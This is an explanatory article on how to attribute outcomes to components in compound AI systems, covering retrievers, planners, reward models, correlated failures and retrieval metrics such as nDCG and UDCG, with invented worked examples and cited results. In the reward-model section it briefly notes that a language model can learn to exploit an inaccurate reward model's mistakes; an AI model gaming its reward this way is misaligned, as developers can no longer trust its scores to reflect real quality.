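# Attributing outcomes to components in multi-part AI systems when component scores and end results disagree

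## Components, whole systems and the two questions about credit

Many AI systems now consist of several parts. A language model, a program that produces text in reply to text, runs alongside programs that search documents, query a database or do arithmetic, and ordinary code passes material between them. Researchers call this a compound AI system. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a system that handles tasks through several interacting components. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2026) treats the design, meaning how the parts connect and take turns, as equal in importance to the parts.

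Developers often build, test and improve the parts separately, and many kinds of parts have their own benchmarks. But a part can score better on its benchmark while the whole system does its job worse. Even when both improve, the change to the part may not have caused the system's improvement. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, describe this as a credit assignment problem: when a system that searches documents gives a wrong answer, the fault may be in the search, the model that wrote the answer, or the interaction between them.

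### An assistant and its parts

Suppose an employee asks her company's AI assistant, "How many days of parental leave do I have left?" A planner breaks the request into steps: find the leave policy, look up the days she has already taken, and subtract. A retriever searches the staff handbook and returns the few passages that match best. A tool call fetches her record from the personnel database. The language model then reads the passages and the record and writes the answer. Some assistants also have a critic, which checks a draft or a proposed action and can send it back. The planner and the critic are often the same language model with different instructions.

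Each of these, like the language model, is a component, a part that an engineer could swap for another without changing the rest. A component score measures one component's output by itself. The usual score for the retriever is recall, which here means the share of questions for which the results include the needed passage. A planner's score might be the share of its plans that match a reference plan. An engineer can compute either score without looking at the system's answers.

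The end-task outcome is what the whole system achieves on the job people use it for. In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, the example is a flight booking: the agent may announce that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. If the employee asks the assistant to book her leave, the entry in the personnel system is what counts. Lee and colleagues write the developer's goal as an average over N queries,

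(1/N) Σ μ(Φ(qᵢ), mᵢ),

where Φ is the whole system, qᵢ a query, mᵢ any information that helps to check the answer, and μ the grade. Recall does not appear in the expression. It matters only through its effect on the final answer.

The scaffold is the code, prompts and tools that turn a language model into an agent, a system that acts over many steps instead of replying once. Usage varies. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts open models, reserves "scaffolding" for what the model works from, such as instructions and tool descriptions, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model and carries out its tool calls. It also records a broad use in which "harness" covers everything except the model. Anthropic treats the two words as synonyms and points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and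 harness together. The broad sense is convenient for questions about credit because it makes the retriever part of the scaffold, while the retriever remains a component with its own score.

### A better retriever and worse answers

Suppose the company replaces its retriever. The numbers below are invented.

| | Old retriever | New retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with the needed passage among the results (recall) | 70% | 78% |
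| Correct answers when the passage is there | 90% | 82% |
| Correct answers when the passage is missing | 30% | 15% |
| Correct answers overall | 72.0% | 67.3% |

The last row follows from the other three. If r is recall, a is the model's accuracy with the passage and b is its accuracy without it, overall accuracy is r × a + (1 − r) × b. The old retriever gives 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.63 + 0.09 = 0.72. The new one gives 0.78 × 0.82 + 0.22 × 0.15 = 0.6396 + 0.033 = 0.6726. Overall accuracy therefore falls by almost 5 points even though recall rises by 8.

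In this story, the new retriever finds the right page more often, but it also returns more distractors, which are passages that look relevant but lack the answer, such as the leave policy of an office in another country. The model sometimes takes its figure from a distractor even when it also has the right page. When the right page is missing, a plausible wrong page does more damage than no page.

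Had the two accuracy rates stayed at 90% and 30%, the extra recall would have lifted overall accuracy to 76.8%, a gain of 4.8 points. Their fall costs about 9.5 points. At the lower rates the new retriever would need a recall of roughly 85% just to draw level with the old one. (This way of splitting the change assumes that the questions for which only the new retriever finds the passage are about as hard as the others. If they are harder, part of the drop from 90% to 82% reflects the questions and not the distractors.)

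Real systems show the same kind of gap. In *DOTRAG* (2026), the search method with the highest retrieval recall on three sets of simple questions reached an answer-level recall of only 67.08%, 63.92% and 37.35% once a language model had to pick the answers out of the results. Text can also be lost between the retriever and the model. *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that in 27% of one set of questions with perfect retrieval, the answer dropped out when the system packed the passages into the limited space the model reads. Zhang and Chang's literature review in *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a full reversal, in which a tool retriever called COLT has higher recall than its rival but a slightly lower rate of tasks judged complete.

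Recall is still a good guide to accuracy when a and b stay constant. Huang (2026), in *What Should an Agent Remember?*, put a small language model at the end of a memory system and varied what reached it. When the required fact reached the model, it answered correctly between 70.7% and 74.7% of the time in every condition, and with no memory it scored zero. Accuracy in this test was close to recall times a constant, so ranking the memory systems by recall also ranks them by accuracy. The test used one model and artificial facts, so a developer with a different model and real documents would have to check again whether a and b stay constant.

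### Benefit and credit

Zhang and Chang distinguish whether a replacement like the new retriever improves the end-task outcome (benefit) from whether the component's better decisions explain the improvement (credit). The two questions call for different evidence.

To establish benefit, a developer runs the whole system with the old part and with the new part on the same tasks and compares the outcomes, without needing any component scores. In the causal notation Frauen and colleagues use, Y(a) is the outcome the system would have if the developer chose version a, and the quantity of interest is the average difference between Y(new) and Y(old). Logs of past use are a poor substitute for this comparison. For example, if a system has been sending its hardest queries to its largest model, that model will look worse in the logs than it is.

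To credit a component's decisions for a change in the outcome, the developer also needs a measure of those decisions under the same conditions as the outcome, and a comparison that changes the decisions while holding fixed everything else that came with the replacement. A new retriever, for example, may return shorter passages, or run fast enough to leave time for another search. If recall and accuracy both go up, the gain in accuracy may have come entirely from these other changes.

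An everyday case has the same structure. An office manager replaces the smoke detectors and on the same day hangs a fire extinguisher under each one. Over the following years, her building suffers much less fire damage than similar buildings nearby. She has good reason to keep the new arrangement but no reason yet to think that the new detectors detect smoke better, because the old ones with extinguishers under them might have done just as well. If a salesman offers her a more sensitive detector, she can't use the damage figures to decide whether to buy it.

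Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, tested something close to this in software. Their agents used tools that could fail silently, for instance by returning incomplete data with no error message. A monitor watched for such failures and sent warnings with a "receipt", a note containing information the agent could use to recover. Zhang and Chang report that the agents completed 35 of 320 runs (10.9%) without the monitor and receipts, and 90 of 320 (28.1%) with them. This shows that the combination helps, at least in workflows with faults of this kind.

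There is less evidence that the monitor's judgement helped. In separate tests, full receipts led to 43 completions out of 114, against 30 for stripped-down ones, so the recovery information clearly helped. Moving the warnings to other moments, without changing their number, made almost no difference (32 completions against 33), though this test was too small to rule out a moderate effect. It also kept the monitor's choice of which runs to warn in, which no test compared with a random choice. A team could reasonably install the whole package on this evidence, but it would have little reason to spend the next month improving the monitor's judgement.

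Huang's memory experiment came closer to answering the question about credit by testing every combination of two factors that an earlier version had confounded. An agent sees ten short facts and then has to show the right one for a question, with a limit of three facts. It keeps either all ten facts or only the last five, and it shows either the most recent facts or those that best match the question. Each cell gives the percentage of questions for which the right fact was among those shown.

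| | Shows the most recent facts | Shows the best-matching facts |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the last five | 31.3 | 46.8 |
| Keeps all ten | 31.3 | 100.0 |

The earlier test in effect compared the bottom right cell with the top left one, and the 68.7-point difference looked like the value of matching facts to the question. Huang corrects this by assigning only 15.5 points to matching, the gain with memory held at five facts, and the other 53.2 to having the whole history available. But the same four cells can also be read in the other order. Giving the agent the whole history first does not change recall, and adding matching afterwards raises it by the full 68.7 points. Both calculations are correct. Most of the gain appears only when the agent has both abilities, so no single number can express the contribution of matching. When one component's effect depends on another, the two are said to interact,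 and this is the main reason subtraction is not enough to divide credit.

### Why teams still score components

Developers still use component scores despite these problems because they are cheap and quick to produce. Measuring a retriever's recall takes a list of questions with known passages and a few minutes of computing. Running a whole agent costs far more. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median of roughly $800 in fees for testing one agent on eight benchmarks, and *EarlyEval* (2026) gives more than $2,200 for a single pass over one coding benchmark with the most expensive of three models. Individual runs can be cheap, but comparing dozens of variants takes a great many of them. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or less than two dollars each. Trials on live users don't require building a benchmark, but Anthropic estimates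 that they take days or weeks to reach a statistically significant result and says they give little indication of why a number moved.

Component scores also help developers find what to fix. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), who build tools for coding agents, note in *Position* that an end-to-end run on one task can take hours and still leave the developer unsure which part failed. They compare this to software testing, where unit tests check one piece of code, integration tests check the pieces together, and programmers have long used both. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) also recommends both and warns that separate tests of retrieval and generation can miss faults that arise only when the two are combined. The analogy seems right up to a point, but a passing unit test usually shows that a function meets its specification, and nobody has written a specification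 for a "good enough" set of passages that holds for every model that might read them. Developers therefore have to check for each system whether a component score predicts the outcome.

The work therefore starts with the ways a better component can harm a system, because they determine what to measure. The next step is to check component scores against outcomes, first for retrievers, then for planners and tool selectors, and then for critics, whose value depends on what their interventions change. Dividing credit comes next and is harder. It requires removing, replacing and combining components, separating the model's effect from the scaffold's and both from chance, and finding the step at which a failed run went wrong. Those methods also inform how to train a component so that its own signal tracks the final outcome. Safety evaluation comes after them because it has all of these difficulties.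 A model's safety score can change when a developer puts the model inside a scaffold, and the components around it may change again after the test, which limits what any component score can establish.

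## Why a better component can make the whole system worse

In the retriever example, the language model stayed the same while its input changed, so retraining it on the new retriever's results may help. But *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) showed that improving one model can make a system worse even after the developers retrain every model that depends on it, and called this a self-defeating improvement.

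### Systems as graphs

Wu and colleagues treat a system as a directed acyclic graph, a set of points joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each point is a model, and an arrow from v to w means that w takes v's output as input, which makes v upstream of w and w downstream of v. Each model has its own fixed test set and its own test loss ℓ, which is lower when the model does better.

Suppose a developer replaces v with v′ and then retrains w by the same method as before, which gives w′. The replacement is a self-defeating improvement if

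ℓ_v(v′) ≤ ℓ_v(v) and yet ℓ_w(w′) > ℓ_w(w)

for at least one downstream model w.

The account assumes that developers train each model separately. Training them together would let developers adjust v based on w's errors, but this is often impractical. A cloud provider may own one of the models, two teams may update theirs on different schedules, or a single model may feed thousands of others with different requirements.

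### Three sources of downstream error

To see where the damage comes from, take a system with just v and w and consider four error rates on w's task. E₀ is the lowest error that any system could reach. E₁ is the lowest that any downstream model could reach when it has to work from v's output. E₂ is the lowest for a downstream model of the type actually in use, and E₃ is the error of the model that training actually produces. The gap between the real system and the ideal one then splits into three parts:

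E₃ − E₀ = (E₁ − E₀) + (E₂ − E₁) + (E₃ − E₂).

If the downstream model gets worse, at least one part must have grown. The table gives Wu and colleagues' names for the parts, with invented numbers.

| Part of the downstream error, in points | With v | With v′ |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream error (E₁ − E₀) | 6 | 4 |
| Downstream approximation error (E₂ − E₁) | 2 | 2 |
| Downstream estimation error (E₃ − E₂) | 3 | 7 |
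| Total | 11 | 13 |

Here v′ passes on more useful information than v did, but the retrained downstream model fails to learn how to use it.

Upstream error grows when v′ does better on its own test but its output contains less of what w needs. One cause is loss mismatch, where the two tests penalise different mistakes. Recall, for instance, does not penalise distractors. Another cause is distribution mismatch, where the tests emphasise different parts of the data. Wu and colleagues imagine an image model that learns to tell cats from dogs and feeds a second model that identifies dog breeds. An improved version might produce nearly the same output for every dog. Cats and dogs would then be easier to separate, but the breed model would lose the information it needs, and retraining the breed model could not recover it.

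Approximation error grows when the better output requires a kind of downstream model that the system doesn't have. Suppose a station lets children under five and adults over 65 travel free, and its ticket gate applies a single cut-off to a camera's estimate of age. The old camera wrongly estimates toddlers' ages as 80, so a gate that opens for anyone over 65 treats everyone correctly. A new camera gets toddlers' ages right. The gate then needs two cut-offs, and with only one it will charge either toddlers or people over 65, wherever the engineer sets it. Wu and colleagues draw the same situation in two dimensions, where a straight line can no longer divide the more accurate predictions into the right groups.

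Estimation error grows when a suitable downstream model exists but training doesn't find it. In Wu and colleagues' illustration, the downstream model can use a curve to separate two groups of points, and it learns from six labelled examples. After the upstream model improves, the best curve is more complicated, and six examples are too few to find it. More training data would fix this, whereas the ticket gate needs a different design and the breed model needs a different input.

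### Two components that feed a third

When a system has two upstream models, u and v, the best version of v depends on which u it is paired with. Wu and colleagues split the upstream error again to show this. The compatibility error is the difference between the best result possible with the actual pair and the best result possible with the same u and its ideal v. Improving u can increase this error even if v doesn't change.

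One way this happens is that the old errors cancelled out. Imagine two thermometers that are each typically wrong by 3 degrees, where one always reads too high by exactly as much as the other reads too low. Their average is perfect. Now replace one with a better thermometer that is typically wrong by only 1 degree, with errors unrelated to those of its partner. The best weighted average of the two is now wrong by about 0.95 degrees. Wu and colleagues' own example uses two classifiers whose mistakes form a pattern that the downstream model exploits to make perfect predictions. When u stops making mistakes, the pattern disappears. (This requires the downstream model to have a different target from u, since otherwise it could simply copy the perfect u.)

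The improved model u′ may also make exactly the same predictions as v, in which case the downstream model loses whatever u used to add. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, give an example from a system where three language models each answer a question and three more debate the answers. With a different model in each answering role, the answers were 8, 3 and −18, and the debaters correctly chose 3. With OpenAI's GPT-4o in every role, all three answers were 8 and the debaters missed the mistake.

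Upgrades may make this kind of duplication more common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that pairs of models often give the same wrong answer and that the overlap is greater among more accurate models. A stronger model in one of the answering roles could therefore answer more questions correctly while adding less to the group.

### The car and pedestrian experiment

Wu and colleagues also found self-defeating improvements in a realistic system like one a self-driving car might use. Two cameras side by side photograph a street. An upstream model estimates disparity, the number of pixels each point shifts between the left and right images. A fixed formula, depth = C / disparity, where C depends on the cameras, converts these shifts into distances, which are used to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. Two downstream models use the cloud and the images, one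 to detect cars and the other to detect pedestrians.

The team trained the disparity model in two ways. The baseline minimised average depth error, and the new version minimised average disparity error. The component was also tested on disparity error, so the new version scored better, with an error of 1.21 against 1.28. The team then trained two detector designs for each version and measured average precision, a detection score on which higher is better. The last column shows the detectors' scores with the true disparities.

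| Detector | Baseline disparity | Improved disparity | True disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

The fourth detector's score hardly changed on this measure, but it fell from 50.49 to 48.29 on another, which compares positions as seen from above. True disparities would have helped every detector a great deal, so the problem is which errors the new version removed.

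For cars, the likely cause is loss mismatch. If C is 400 for a pair of cameras, a car 10 metres away has a disparity of 40 pixels, and underestimating that by one pixel misplaces the car by about a quarter of a metre. At 50 metres the disparity is 8 pixels, and the same mistake misplaces the car by about 7 metres. The component's test counts the two mistakes equally. The new version had an error of about 1.2 pixels at every distance, while the baseline had an error of 1.32 pixels within 20 metres and about 1.1 beyond that. So the new version was better at close range but worse far away, where most of the cars are.

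That can't explain the pedestrians, because their test only counted people within 20 metres, where the new version was more accurate. Wu and colleagues suspected the training data instead. The detectors had learned from pedestrians at all distances, and the distant ones were now noisier. When the team trained the detectors on nearby pedestrians only, the new disparity model raised Point-RCNN from 30.53 to 34.20 and Frustum PointNet from 44.10 to 46.14. This puts the fault in the downstream training. However, Point-RCNN had already reached 34.42 with the baseline and all the pedestrians, so the new model and the restricted training together gained nothing for that design.

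The table gives one figure per setting with no error bars, so the drops of about one point for cars could be partly due to chance. The drop of nearly seven points for pedestrians is harder to attribute to chance, especially since a change that should help if the explanation is right reversed it.

### Why success rates do not multiply

Multiplying the success rates of components can mispredict how often the whole system succeeds, because one component's success may be correlated with another's. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives a minimal example in which an agent has two steps that each succeed half the time. Multiplication predicts that the agent succeeds in a quarter of runs. But it succeeds half the time if both steps need the same coin flip to land heads, and never if one step needs heads and the other needs tails.

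*Estimating Performance of Pipelined Spoken Language Translation Systems* (Rayner, Carter and colleagues, 1994) measured this effect in a system that translated spoken English about air travel into Swedish. The researchers ran 1,001 utterances through four stages and had skilled judges check the result of each stage. The first stage, speech recognition, succeeded 78.8% of the time. When a stage failed and the researchers could supply the correct output, they did so and restarted the process from there. They could then compare how well later stages handled utterances that had needed a correction and utterances that had not.

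| Stage | Success with no earlier error | Success after a corrected error |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing the sentence | 89.5% | 63.7% |
| Analysing it with a faster, reduced grammar | 92.5% | 74.8% |
| Producing the Swedish | 82.5% | 63.3% |

The corrected utterances did much worse at every stage, even though the earlier mistakes were gone. Utterances that are hard to recognise are also hard to analyse and translate. Over all the utterances each stage could be tested on, the success rates were 78.8%, 84.1%, 89.7% and 78.2%, which multiply to 46.5%, a predicted error rate of 53.5%. The measured error rate was 46.2%. (Multiplying 78.8% by the middle column of the table gives the right answer, because each of those rates already takes account of what came before.)

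The gap was just as large for utterances of ten words or fewer (45.1% predicted error, 37.8% measured), which suggests that long sentences did not cause it. Rayner and colleagues think it more likely that all the components had learned from similar material, so unusual wording caused problems for each of them.

The recogniser passes on mostly easy utterances, so perfect recognition would give the later stages harder ones as well. Of the 212 misrecognised utterances, only 101 got through both analysis stages after correction. If 63.3% of those yield good Swedish, perfect recognition would raise the share of good translations from 53.8% to about 60%, compared with about 68% if the later stages kept their success rates. The last stage's success rate would also drop slightly, from 82.5% to about 80%, with no change to that stage. Correlation of this kind reduces the benefit of an upgrade, but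 it can't make the benefit negative as long as the new component keeps every success of the old one.

Recent agents show the same pattern over longer sequences. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests chains of dependent software requests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the subtasks when given them one at a time. Multiplying that rate over a chain of twenty predicts about 35% success, but the model achieved 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from grading, because a chain can pass even if it fails some intermediate checks.

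Shared weaknesses make a backup or a second opinion less reliable than multiplication predicts, although they make a chain more reliable. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports an experiment with two agents that ran on the same model and failed 39.4% and 37.2% of their missions. If the failures had been independent, both agents would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%. Using models from different companies reduced the overlap but didn't remove it. The overlap also appeared when neither agent received the other's output, so mistakes passed between agents can't be the only cause.

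### Language-model agents

Wu and colleagues' definition covers only improvements that make the downstream model worse even after it is retrained. Developers of language-model agents usually can't retrain the downstream model, because they buy access to a finished model and can change only its instructions. The term "self-defeating improvement" is therefore more useful if it covers any change that raises a component's own score and worsens something downstream, with or without retraining. This wider sense adds another source of error, the difference between the downstream model as it is and as it would be after retraining. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, had already found an example in an image-captioning system. Correcting the list of objects in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses made the caption worse, because the language component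 assigned such a bear a low probability and described a person instead.

In one common setting, the downstream language model does keep learning. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, which scores its answers so that training can favour the better ones. Benchmarks judge reward models by accuracy, the share of answer pairs they rank correctly. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) found that moderately accurate reward models produced better language models than the most accurate ones. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an explanation in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers the language model is likely to produce, the scores give training little information about which answers to favour, and training is slow even if the reward model ranks them correctly.

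They tested this by taking the scores that defined the right answers in their experiment and moving them closer together without changing their order. This produced a reward model with perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.111. Their five ordinary reward models ranked only 59% to 66% of the language model's own answer pairs correctly but had variances between 0.314 and 0.630. The perfect one trained the language model more slowly than less accurate ones did. In Wu and colleagues' terms this looks like estimation error, since the scores contain all the information but training fails to use it in the time available. Accuracy still matters in longer training, because a language model can learn to exploit an inaccurate reward model's mistakes. And if a system simply generates several answers and returns the one with the highest score, a perfectly accurate reward model is always best. The value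 of a component's accuracy therefore depends on how the rest of the system uses the component.

Agents also break the assumption that the graph has no cycles. A planner sends a goal to an actor, the actor reports what happened, and the planner revises the goal, so each is upstream of the other. Treating each call as a separate node removes the cycle, with the planner's second call downstream of the actor's first. But replacing the planner then changes many nodes at once, and later calls depend on what happened earlier in the run.

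Mistakes can lead to more mistakes in such loops. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites results from a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Harder tasks probably explain some of that difference. In the paper's simple model of such runs, long-run success depends mainly on how readily the agent detects and repairs its errors. A component that makes fewer errors could therefore still make the system worse if the remaining errors were harder to notice.

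Using the same model in both roles doesn't guarantee that they work well together either. In *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a planner and an actor describe the same situation in puzzle games and checked whether the descriptions agreed. The descriptions conflicted at 26.5% of handovers with Anthropic's Opus 5 in both roles, and at 41.6% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. Conflicts became more frequent as the gap in ability between the two roles widened, which suggests that upgrading only one of them can lead to more conflicts.

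At least one conflict occurred in 85% of the failed runs they analysed. Successful runs may contain conflicts too, so this figure alone doesn't show that conflicts cause failure, but the team also intervened directly. When the actor received an impossible goal, it correctly handed the task back 0.4% of the time without the relevant facts and 94.5% of the time with them. Supplying both roles with the true state of the game raised success from 47.2% to 84.1% for one pair of models. Some of that gain must come from having correct information rather than from agreement between the roles.

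### When component gains always help

Chen and colleagues set out conditions under which choosing the best model for each part yields the best system. They are that

- the whole system never does worse when a part does better;
- the ranking of models for a part is the same whichever models fill the other parts;
- putting a better model in one part never makes another part do worse.

They acknowledge that real systems don't always satisfy these conditions. The conditions have to hold on every task, so an average score can't show that they do. Suppose the company's new retriever finds the needed passage for 18 questions in a hundred that the old one missed but loses it for 10 others, so recall rises from 70% to 78%. If the language model could answer 9 of the 10 lost questions when it had the passage, but can answer only 5 of the 18 gained ones, the assistant gives four fewer correct answers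 per hundred. The drop comes entirely from the change in which passages the retriever finds, since this example has no extra distractors and the language model is as good as before.

In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) paired different models as planner and executor, the part that carries out the plan, and found that which planner works better can depend on the executor. On MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was a better planner than Zhipu's GLM-5.1 when MiniMax-M2.7 was the executor (80.4% against 69.9%), but far worse when Claude Opus 4.6 was the executor (35.4% against 79.1%). On FinanceBench, a set of questions about financial documents, replacing a small planner with a larger one from the same family lowered accuracy from 28.7% to 20.0% with a small executor and from 60.0% to 57.3% with a large one.

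Such reversals are a minority. Jiang and colleagues' results include 64 comparisons in which a stronger model replaces a weaker one in a single role. Accuracy rose in 52 of them, fell in 10 and stayed the same in 2. Half of the falls were about three points or less, close to the uncertainty in the individual scores. "Stronger" here means larger, or better when filling both roles, so these comparisons don't test a planning score directly. Results for particular pairings can also be unstable. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ranked 27 combinations of models in three roles, and the rankings from repeated runs correlated only weakly (0.09 to 0.28). A developer can reasonably expect a stronger model to help, but has to run the whole system more than once to find out.

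## Checking retrieval scores against final answers

Developers still choose retrievers using standard search-engine scores, which existed long before anyone passed search results to language models. Several groups have compared these scores with the quality of the final answers, and their findings seem at first to conflict.

### Recall and nDCG

When a question needs several passages, recall is the share of them that the retriever returns, in any order. The other standard score, nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), gives more credit to relevant passages near the top of the list. A relevant passage at position i adds 1/log₂(i + 1) to the total, and an irrelevant one adds nothing. Dividing the total by the highest total any ordering could reach gives a score between 0 and 1.

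Suppose a question needs two passages and the retriever returns five, with the needed ones ranked first and fourth. Recall is 2/2, or 100%. Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) is 1/log₂2 + 1/log₂5 = 1 + 0.43 = 1.43. The best ordering would rank the two passages first and second, for a DCG of 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so nDCG is 1.43/1.63 = 0.88.

The discount exists because people read search results from the top and may stop at any point, so a passage further down is less likely to help them. The calculation doesn't penalize irrelevant results because people can skip them. Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, argue that neither assumption holds for a language model, which takes in all the passages together and may draw its answer from the wrong one.

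### Passages that mislead the model

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measure how strongly an irrelevant passage misleads a model. They show the model a question q and a single irrelevant passage p, and tell it to answer from the passage or else reply "NO-RESPONSE". The distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p).

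For the question "When was Abraham Lincoln born?", a passage giving his eldest son's birthday could have a high distracting effect. A model may also ignore the instruction and answer from memory, which would raise the measured effect for every passage. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the measure to rank passages for the same question.

Trappolini and colleagues then gave six models one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones, which were either all weak distractors (an effect below 0.2) or all hard ones (above 0.8). The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

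| Model | With four weak distractors | With four hard distractors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 81.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 |
| Llama 8B | 89.4 | 82.2 | 7.2 |
| Llama 70B | 90.3 | 83.5 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 4B | 84.0 | 78.9 | 5.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 88.3 | 82.0 | 6.3 |
| Qwen 7B | 87.8 | 78.7 | 9.1 |

Both conditions have one relevant passage among five, so recall and nDCG are the same in each. Most of these models are small and all are at least a year old, but the largest lost about as much accuracy as the others.

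Better retrievers tend to return harder distractors. Amiraz and colleagues found that the irrelevant passages a retriever ranks highest are also the most distracting. Adding a reranker, a second model that reorders the first results, raised the average distracting effect among the top five. The likely reason is that an irrelevant passage has to look like an answer to get past a good retriever, and the same resemblance misleads the language model. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, found at least one hard distractor in the top ten for over 60% of questions when they used a retriever that compares texts by meaning. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the usual name for systems that answer from retrieved passages.)

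Even so, the better retrievers led to better answers in the same experiments, because the extra relevant passages outweighed any harm from the extra distractors. Qwen 2.5 7B, reading the top five passages in ranked order, answered 51.2% of questions correctly with BM25, a long-established keyword-matching method. It answered 59.3% correctly with BM25 and a reranker, 68.0% with the meaning-based retriever, and 68.5% with that retriever and a reranker.

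Passage order affects answer accuracy less than it affects nDCG. When Cuconasu and colleagues moved one relevant passage through five positions among weak distractors, accuracy was 80.8%, 79.0%, 79.2%, 79.9% and 82.7%. nDCG falls from 1 at the first position to 0.39 at the fifth, where accuracy was highest. The relevant passage helped most at the two ends of the list, but hard distractors also did the most harm there. In real search results these effects largely cancel out, because relevant passages and hard distractors both tend to rank near the top. Arranging real results around the positions where the model performed best worked no better than shuffling them.

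### Scoring passages by how the model uses them

Trappolini and colleagues propose a replacement for nDCG called UDCG (Utility and Distraction-aware Cumulative Gain). It uses the same test, in which the model sees one passage and may decline to answer. If the passage is relevant, the probability of an answer counts as a positive utility u⁺. If the passage is irrelevant, the same probability counts as a negative utility u⁻. For k passages,

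UDCG = σ( (1/k) Σ uᵢ⁺ + (γ/k) Σ uᵢ⁻ ),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) keeps the result between 0 and 1, and γ = 1/3 gives distraction a third of the weight of usefulness.

UDCG can differ between two lists that have the same recall and nDCG. For a list with one relevant passage with a utility of 0.9 and four weak distractors at −0.1 each, the sum inside σ is 0.9/5 − 0.4/15 = 0.153, so UDCG is 0.54. With four hard distractors at −0.9 each, the sum is 0.9/5 − 3.6/15 = −0.06 and UDCG is 0.485.

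To test UDCG, the team built ten sets of five passages for each question and ranked the sets by the answers they led to, with correct answers first, then refusals, then wrong answers. They then compared this ranking with each metric's ranking. They report an improvement of up to 36% over nDCG. Averaged over all six models and five sets of questions, the correlation rises from 0.54 with nDCG to 0.64 with UDCG, a gain of 18%.

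In their results on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, the average correlation is 0.52 for nDCG, 0.55 for precision (the share of passages that are relevant), 0.58 for UDCG without the distraction term and 0.61 for the full version. Ignoring position, grading relevant passages by usefulness and penalising distractors each add about 0.03.

The test is a limited guide to choosing a retriever. The experiment drew its passage sets at random from one retriever's top 25, so it compared sets of passages rather than retrievers. It also counted an answer as correct only if a relevant passage was present, which favours any metric built on relevance. And UDCG requires the model's output probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

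*Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Salemi and Zamani, 2024) introduces eRAG, a forerunner of UDCG. Like UDCG, eRAG gives the model one passage at a time, but it grades the resulting answer and uses that grade as the passage's relevance label. A standard formula such as precision or nDCG then combines the labels. On Natural Questions, eRAG's correlation with the quality of the final answers reached 0.53, compared with at most 0.22 for scores from human relevance labels (both are Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between rankings). Those experiments used very small models that read 50 passages at once.

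In Trappolini and colleagues' test, eRAG did worse than nDCG, with correlations near zero on some question sets. They attribute this to eRAG ignoring distractors and grading answers crudely by overlapping words. Another possible cause is that eRAG credits irrelevant passages when the model can answer correctly without them. Trappolini and colleagues' rules gave no credit for such answers.

### Better retrieval in search agents

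The strongest evidence that retrieval quality matters comes from agents that search many times. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pairs 830 very hard research questions with a collection of about 100,000 documents. Annotators marked the documents that contain the evidence for each answer. Because the collection is fixed, researchers can swap the retriever and keep everything else the same.

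The table compares five retrievers. The second column gives each retriever's nDCG when it searches with the original question, and the other columns give the accuracy of two agents that write their own searches.

| Retriever | nDCG (%) | Accuracy with Qwen3-32B (%) | Accuracy with GPT-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-Embed-0.6B | 8.0 | 4.1 | not tested |
| Qwen3-Embed-4B | 14.0 | 7.8 | not tested |
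| ReasonIR-8B | 16.8 | 9.2 | not tested |
| Qwen3-Embed-8B | 20.3 | 10.4 | 70.1 |

With Qwen3-32B, the retrievers rank in the same order by nDCG as by accuracy. Replacing BM25 with the best retriever raised accuracy for every agent tested, and GPT-5 also needed slightly fewer searches (21.7 per question instead of 23.2). But GPT-5's accuracy rose by only a quarter, even though the best retriever's nDCG is more than twelve times that of BM25.

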